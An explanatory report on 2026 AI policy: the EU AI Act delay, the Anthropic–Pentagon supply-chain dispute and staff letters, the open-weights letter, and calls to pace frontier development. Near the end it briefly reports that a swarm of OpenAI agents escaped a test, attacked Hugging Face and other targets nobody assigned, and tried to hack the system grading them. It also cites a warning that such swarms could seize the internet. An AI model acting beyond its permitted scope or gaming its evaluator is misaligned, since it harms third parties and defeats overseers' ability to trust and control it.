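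The civil society groups objected most sharply to the argument about standards. Companies supply many of the experts who write them, and the signers said that industry was mainly responsible for the delay it was now using as an excuse. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, points instead to the enormous scale of the task and to disputes among hundreds of experts about working methods and participation. Neither account proves that companies stalled on purpose, but the groups identified a real problem with incentives. Companies that help write the standards can gain by working slowly if missing standards postpone the law.

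The Commission's November proposal would have made that problem worse, because the high-risk duties would have started when standards and other guidance were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. The Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead.

The civil society groups lost on their main request, since the EU both delayed and reopened the Act. The duties for general-purpose models did start on time, as the groups wanted, but probably because the code of practice was ready. Legislators also added a ban on sexual images made without consent, which the groups hadn't requested, in response to the spread of "nudification" apps.

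Civil society organisations called the November package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn companies against treating the final amendment as a broad pause, since most of the Act still applies. But people denied a job or a loan by an AI system must wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protections. If important standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can cite this delay when they ask for another.

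## Staff letters in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2018, a staff letter helped push Google out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video project. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to reject military terms that Anthropic had just refused. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, and Google signed its own two months later.

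### Google's weapons pledge

About 4,000 people eventually signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. They wanted Google to cancel its work on the project and promise never to build technology for war. Several employees resigned, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

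Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. The pledge was voluntary, so the company could withdraw it at any time, and by then its managers no longer faced a staff revolt. Still, the 2018 campaign made Google wary of defense work in general, so it probably affected other contracts besides Maven.

### The deadline and the designation

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for work such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those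 two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

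Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court. The table is based on the San Francisco court's order, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

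| | Military procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| What the Pentagon can block | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Claude in the Pentagon's own systems and in contractors' work for it |
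| Latest ruling | Federal court in San Francisco set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither designation is as broad as Hegseth's announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers conceded in the San Francisco case that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Contractors could also use it as a tool to write software for military systems under the designation in that case.

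But more than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries about the announcement, and the company estimated that full enforcement would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The San Francisco court suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, which limited the losses. The other designation was still in force in November, but it did not stop investors from buying shares when Anthropic went public.

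### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By the day of the deadline, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

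WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on the letter at the end of February. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar later put it at nearly a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

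The signers thought the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that its rival would accept the terms. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece 2026). This is correct if each company prefers to refuse as long as the other does too, because once both know this, they can safely hold out. But a company that would rather have the contract than see everyone refuse would still sign, even if it knew the other was willing to refuse.

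The letter also showed what employees wanted, but each company needed to know what the other's executives would do. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already negotiating with the Pentagon in the week he publicly said OpenAI would refuse to allow its models in autonomous weapons. The executives could not safely have promised each other to refuse the Pentagon's terms either, because such an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law.

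### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon thinks that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier's terms of service should not add limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons could accept the Pentagon's general point, since voters can remove a president but not an AI company's chief executive.

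Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, added practical reasons. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports connected this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him wonder whether Anthropic might disable its software. If a commander can't rule that out, relying on the software could endanger troops.

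Anthropic said it had no objection to that use of Claude, and it showed in the San Francisco case that it cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and political judgments into the next version. This argument is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model and the Pentagon will want new versions as the technology improves. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

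However, any AI supplier could train a model that way, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Michael attributed this partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which led the San Francisco court to conclude that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which he would be unlikely to write if he thought the company might sabotage the military.

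These concerns give the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed that and had offered to help with the switch. The concerns are a weaker reason to designate Anthropic a security risk, but the two judges in the Washington majority found the designation lawful. They ruled that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude.

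### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two match what the staff letter asked for.

The published contract language is looser than that list. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Where no rule requires human control, that clause does not restrict the system's use. OpenAI replies that it has other protections. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and keeps its own safety software and staff involved. It also says later changes to the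 law or Pentagon policy would not weaken the contract.

The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has to take OpenAI's word for this, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from other companies. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

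The staff letter probably had little effect on the original limits, because Altman had already endorsed Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons and was negotiating before most of the signers added their names. It may have had more effect on the amendment, since nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed by then, but criticism from journalists also gave the company a reason to tighten the contract.

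Google's staff achieved less. On 27 April more than 580 of them signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to the newsletter Memorandum. On 28 April Google confirmed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web.

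Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a Google spokesperson said AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That statement is only an opinion unless the contract enforces it, and Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models.

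Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The April letter came too late to have caused this, but the caution Google learned from Maven might have. Google apparently still distinguishes between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose model. That distinction is less reassuring on a classified network, where Google may never learn what the model is used for.

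### Why employees have leverage, and how they lose it

Staff can influence an employer when they are hard to replace and might leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military contract would earn an AI company $100 million in profit and 1,000 employees sign a letter against it. If each departure would cost $3 million in hiring and delayed work, the contract would lose the company money only if at least 34 of them left. If the signers include star researchers whose departures would cost $50 million each, three such departures would be enough. Managers therefore have reason to care less about how many people signed than about who signed and whether they would leave.

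Few employees have quit over the dispute. Fortune reported in March that OpenAI had lost at least one, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. A letter is a weak threat if most signers will stay whatever the company does. The April letter at Google also had only about a seventh as many signatures as the Maven letter, although the company's workforce had more than doubled since the Maven letter.

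An employer can also divide the signers by granting part of what they want. For example, if 50 people would resign over an unrestricted contract but only 20 over one with published limits, the company can publish limits and sign without satisfying the 20. This may be what happened at OpenAI, whose employees could tell themselves that the company had kept the same limits as Anthropic. Vague wording helps the employer because staff who disagree about what a contract permits will find it hard to organise against it.

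Staff have less to gain from resigning when a competitor will take the work. By late April, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had both agreed to supply models for classified use, so the Pentagon would have AI on its classified networks even if Google employees kept their own company out. Employees who mainly want to avoid taking part might still leave, but those who mainly want to prevent harm may decide they can do more by staying.

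The government's punishment of Anthropic probably weakened staff leverage the most. Google lost a contract when it left Maven in 2018, but in 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon's terms also risked a designation that would frighten its other customers. If that penalty cost the company in the example $2 billion, more than 700 of the 1,000 signers would have to leave before accepting the contract became more expensive than refusing it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

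Anthropic's refusal may have helped its rivals' employees by giving them somewhere else to work. A researcher who objects to a military contract can threaten to resign more credibly if a competitor with stricter limits is hiring. But Anthropic can't hire everyone, and most signers presumably have other reasons to stay.

### Little sign of an effect on the government

Unlike the staff who signed the July letter on pacing, these signers addressed their employers, so they could influence the Pentagon only if enough companies held out. But by the end of April, OpenAI, xAI and Google had agreements with the Pentagon that allowed lawful uses in general. OpenAI had told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms, but the designation remained.

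Employees of OpenAI and Google also tried to influence the courts by filing friend-of-the-court briefs in their own names. Such briefs let outsiders offer a court their views. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows no brief from either company in the Washington case. Four technology trade associations, including TechNet (2026), supported Anthropic there, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed in support of the Pentagon.

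The San Francisco court cited a brief by 38 AI employees, who warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI. Their warning supported one part of Anthropic's free-speech claim, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking. But the government had not disputed that part, so Anthropic would probably have won without the brief.

A staff brief made no visible difference in Washington. In April the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict". In September the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. A month earlier, the court in San Francisco had reached the opposite conclusion about the Pentagon's motive. Staff support for Anthropic had little bearing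 on the question of motive.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

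Officials also disagree about Anthropic. In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, as Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. In late November the request for a rehearing was still pending, and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

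## The July 2026 company letter defending open-weight models

In July 2026, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic, still in a dispute with the Pentagon, was the only frontier developer that didn't sign. The government had imposed no general restriction by late November, but it had already favored open-weight models for at least a year before the letter. The letter probably reinforced that preference and may not have prevented any restrictions.

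### Why companies feared a ban

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Quartz (2026), Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 outperformed it overall. American companies were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department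 blacklist that could cut off American access to Moonshot's models. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The threat was believable because parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese models before. In 2025 officials considered blacklisting several Chinese AI developers, publishing a security warning about them, making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for breaches, and using supply-chain rules against the models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four, as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and the advocates of restrictions were gaining influence.

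The government had also just shown how quickly it could act against a closed model. In June, after disagreeing with Anthropic about how serious a security vulnerability was, it imposed export controls that took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison thought this made the signers' concern reasonable. The shutdown also illustrated an advantage of open weights, since the government can't easily delete copies that customers have downloaded.

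### Who signed, and when

Microsoft organised and hosted the letter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). When Microsoft and the other signers released the letter on 24 July, it had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Palantir. Three days later, PPC Land reported 77, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations.

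Google signed late, so early reports differ on whether it was a signatory. On launch day, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* correctly named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as missing. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, and both appear on Microsoft's later list.

### The signers' case

The signers argued that open weights let a hospital, a startup or a university adapt an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Customers can switch suppliers more easily and keep control of their data. Developers, cloud companies and chipmakers have to compete harder if many organisations can run the same model.

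On security, the companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers would find flaws a closed developer might miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had just used open models to investigate an attack. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked it in July, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs. Their security rules blocked the requests, so it used open models on its own computers, Axios reported.

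The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer can't recall weights after releasing them, and altered copies are hard to trace. The signers still said a ban was the wrong response.

The signers relied heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read software, find a fault and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. A criminal who prefers the unsafe version can also keep it. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee also cites reports that someone breached several South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

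The signers asked officials not to confuse distillation, a normal technique, with theft. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. They did not mention China, although the dispute was mainly about Chinese models. Officials could therefore accept everything in the letter and still act against Moonshot.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and agreed that they widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He also agreed that the law should target abusive distillation specifically.

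Amodei disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well. In software, defenders can sometimes release a fix within hours. The signers' argument about cybersecurity could therefore be right without applying to biological weapons.

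He also thought that a ban on Chinese models at American companies would miss the people he worried about. The Chinese military would not need an open release to use a Chinese model, and terrorists would ignore the ban. He proposed three other measures:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- stop industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

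Amodei and the signers disagree most about the testing proposal. If a closed model can help make a biological weapon, its developer might still pass the test by adding filters and watching for suspicious users. An open model's developer can't rely on either, because users can remove the filters and run the model privately. The same test could therefore block the most capable open models even if the law treated all models equally. Amodei would use test results to decide whether to block them. A signer might reply that officials will set the passing standard and closed developers will lobby them about it.

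### How each company's business bears on its position

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs AI models, so it gains when more people run them. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it had also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer and one of the letter's first 25 signers. Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models.

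Some signers depended directly on Chinese models. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of these models and estimated that replacing one could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to closed models, so a ban on cheaper rivals would have helped them. Their signatures were therefore more informative than Nvidia's, though not by much. Five days before the letter, David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Signing let both companies answer him easily without committing to release anything.

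Anthropic had more to gain from action against Moonshot than any other company, because Moonshot had allegedly copied its Fable model. Stricter chip controls would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Next Web noted this conflict of interest but said it did not make the safety case wrong. Nvidia's interest does not make the signers' argument wrong either, because Hugging Face's experience would support it no matter who cited it.

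### What Washington did from August to November

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework is voluntary, covers only closed models, and does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This looked like a success for the signers, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might include open models later. Some people in the industry also feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

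Officials and members of Congress then focused on Chinese models and distillation. The table draws on Zhou; coverage of the House report by The Record and IANS; Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026); and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Action | Effect on open-weight models |
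|---|---|---|
| September | The NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about Chinese distillation | No restriction |
| 1 October | Two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act | Would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them |
| By mid-October | The Senate's proposed defense bill included a ban on many Chinese models | Would apply to the Pentagon and cover models derived from the banned ones |
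| 19 November | A Commerce Department rule took effect | Limits Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centers |
| 20 November | Two House committees reported on Chinese open-weight models | Warned American companies against them and called for American alternatives |

Congress was slow to act on distillation as well. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would identify and punish foreign companies that copy closed American models, cleared a House committee 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

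As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. In November it added seven companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary, but for suspected diversion of chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had reduced by 90 to 99 percent how much of its models' reasoning others could extract. By late November Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because such safeguards at American developers were working. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

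These events matched Amodei's list more closely than the letter, except that the government still didn't require safety tests. But Anthropic can't claim much credit for the chip rule, because Washington had been restricting chip exports to China for years and had begun investigating the suspected chip diversion in 2024.

### Whether the letter changed anything

The letter probably made little difference for American open-weight models because the administration already supported them. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan said open models have "geostrategic value", FedScoop reported. Kratsios had also distinguished legitimate distillation from industrial-scale copying two days before the signers asked officials to do so. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described that distinction as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models,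 which is roughly what happened.

The letter had a better chance of affecting policy on Chinese models, where officials disagreed. More than 270 organisations gave opponents of a ban a long list of American businesses that might object. But several other things also made a ban less likely:

- Huang met Trump, Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the week after the letter, and Nvidia's staff took part in meetings on the framework.
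- On 23 July British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other leading models.
- Officials could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, a problem that led Just Security to predict that a rushed ban would fail.
- Sacks suggested that the companies' own defenses against distillation could reduce the need for government action.

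The framework is weak evidence for the letter's influence. It relies on developers who want to cooperate with the US government, so it was never a suitable way to control Moonshot or Alibaba, as one lobbyist argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The letter also had no visible effect on the House investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which began in April and continued after the letter. The committees' call for American alternatives resembles what the signers wanted, but the chairmen made it because they feared dependence on China. The signers had also requested more computing power for startups and funding for shared training resources, but none of the measures in the table provides either.

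### Why stopping a rule is hard to prove

Most rules that officials consider never take effect, so the absence of a ban is only weak evidence that the letter worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban had a 20 percent chance without the letter, and that an observer thinks the letter was equally likely to have halved that chance or done nothing. The probability of no ban was then 90 percent if the letter worked and 80 percent if it did nothing, so seeing no ban should raise the observer's probability that it worked from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

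A letter that asks for a new law can produce clearer evidence. If the law had a 5 percent chance of passing without the letter and a 10 percent chance with an effective letter, its passage would raise the same observer's estimate that the letter was effective from 50 to 67 percent. An effective letter halves the risk of a ban in the first example and doubles the chance of a law in the second, but passing an unlikely law is much more surprising than avoiding an unlikely ban.

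Success in stopping a rule is easier to see if a decision was imminent and people recorded where the decision-makers stood. During the 2012 website blackout, the Senate was about to vote on PIPA and ProPublica was keeping a public list of members' positions. In July 2026, no ban had a date or a published text. Officials may have been preparing one, or they may have mentioned sanctions mainly to pressure Moonshot. Internal memos could show whether anyone dropped a proposal because of the letter, but the White House has not published even the framework it adopted.

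The result could also change. If the Senate's defense provision becomes law, Pentagon contractors may stop using Chinese models in their other work because keeping two sets of software is expensive. A serious attack using an open-weight model could also revive the case for a wider ban. If that ban passed, the signers would at most have delayed it.

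## Public statements on AI danger, from the 2023 letters to the 2026 White House accord

Four days after Microsoft published its open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Two months later, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The accord provided no such tools, and the summer's security incidents probably did more than the letter to bring it about.

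### Three earlier statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI. The signers asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

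Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the request came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement was easy for them to sign because it did not mention a pause, a law or any other obligation for their companies.

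In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it would also develop an executive order and pursue legislation. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October, President Biden signed the order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

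The May statement may have helped, but the White House had met the chief executives earlier that month and had published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" in 2022. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports, and Congress never passed a law to replace it.

The Future of Life Institute published another statement in October 2025. Its signers wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no prohibition followed. Eleven months later, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*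 (2026).

### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more specific than the extinction statement and much milder than the two from the Future of Life Institute. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later if they have to.

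The signatories were mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors and each generation builds the next one faster. This is more dangerous if the systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what their developers intended. People might then lose control of the process before noticing anything was wrong.

The signers did not name any specific tools. Experts who spoke to Nolan suggested something like nuclear arms control, with a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. That body might need, for example, a way to check how much computing power each company uses to train models. The vague wording probably made it easier for people at rival companies to sign, but it gave officials little they could put into practice.

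The letter had 1,134 signatures when it was published and more than 1,300 within a week. The signatories included Amodei, Google's head of AI safety, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

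This makes it an unusual staff letter. The Google employees who opposed classified military work in April publicly disagreed with their managers, but the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed in July agreed with theirs, so their signatures are weaker evidence of how strongly they held their views. Meta's signers took more of a risk. On the day their chief scientist signed, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

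### Why competitors want to slow down together

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

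A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains 1 point by breaking it. A penalty can work if it makes the expected loss from cheating greater than 1 point. The penalty must be more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and more than 10 if they catch only a tenth. Better detection therefore lets governments use milder penalties, which is a good reason to build detection tools before anyone needs them.

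The companies might be less tempted to cheat than the table assumes. If they fear an accident enough, racing alone might be worth only 2 points to them. Each would then race only because it expected the other to, so knowing what the other thinks would help, as in the dispute over the Pentagon's terms. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

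A foreign competitor could make the agreement worthless. If a Chinese company caught up while A and B slowed down, and A and B each got 0.5 points instead of 3, both would rather race and get 1, even if they could verify each other's conduct perfectly. The economist Christian Catalini raised this objection to the letter, asking "why would China wait?" The objection is strong against a purely American slowdown, but the signers had asked for an international effort.

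Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Altman said the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. After an accident, a company may fear another one more than losing a few weeks to its rivals. A slowdown of a year or two is much harder to accept when nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown now

On 12 September Amodei went further than the July letter, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He said he was convinced partly because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its own successors.

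The other was the Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and estimated that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

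He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. Even an extra year or two, he argued, could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are good enough to teach researchers how AI goes wrong. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
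2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything by itself but would help outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

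Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Their agreement was remarkable because they compete so fiercely, but a social media post did not oblige any of them to do anything.

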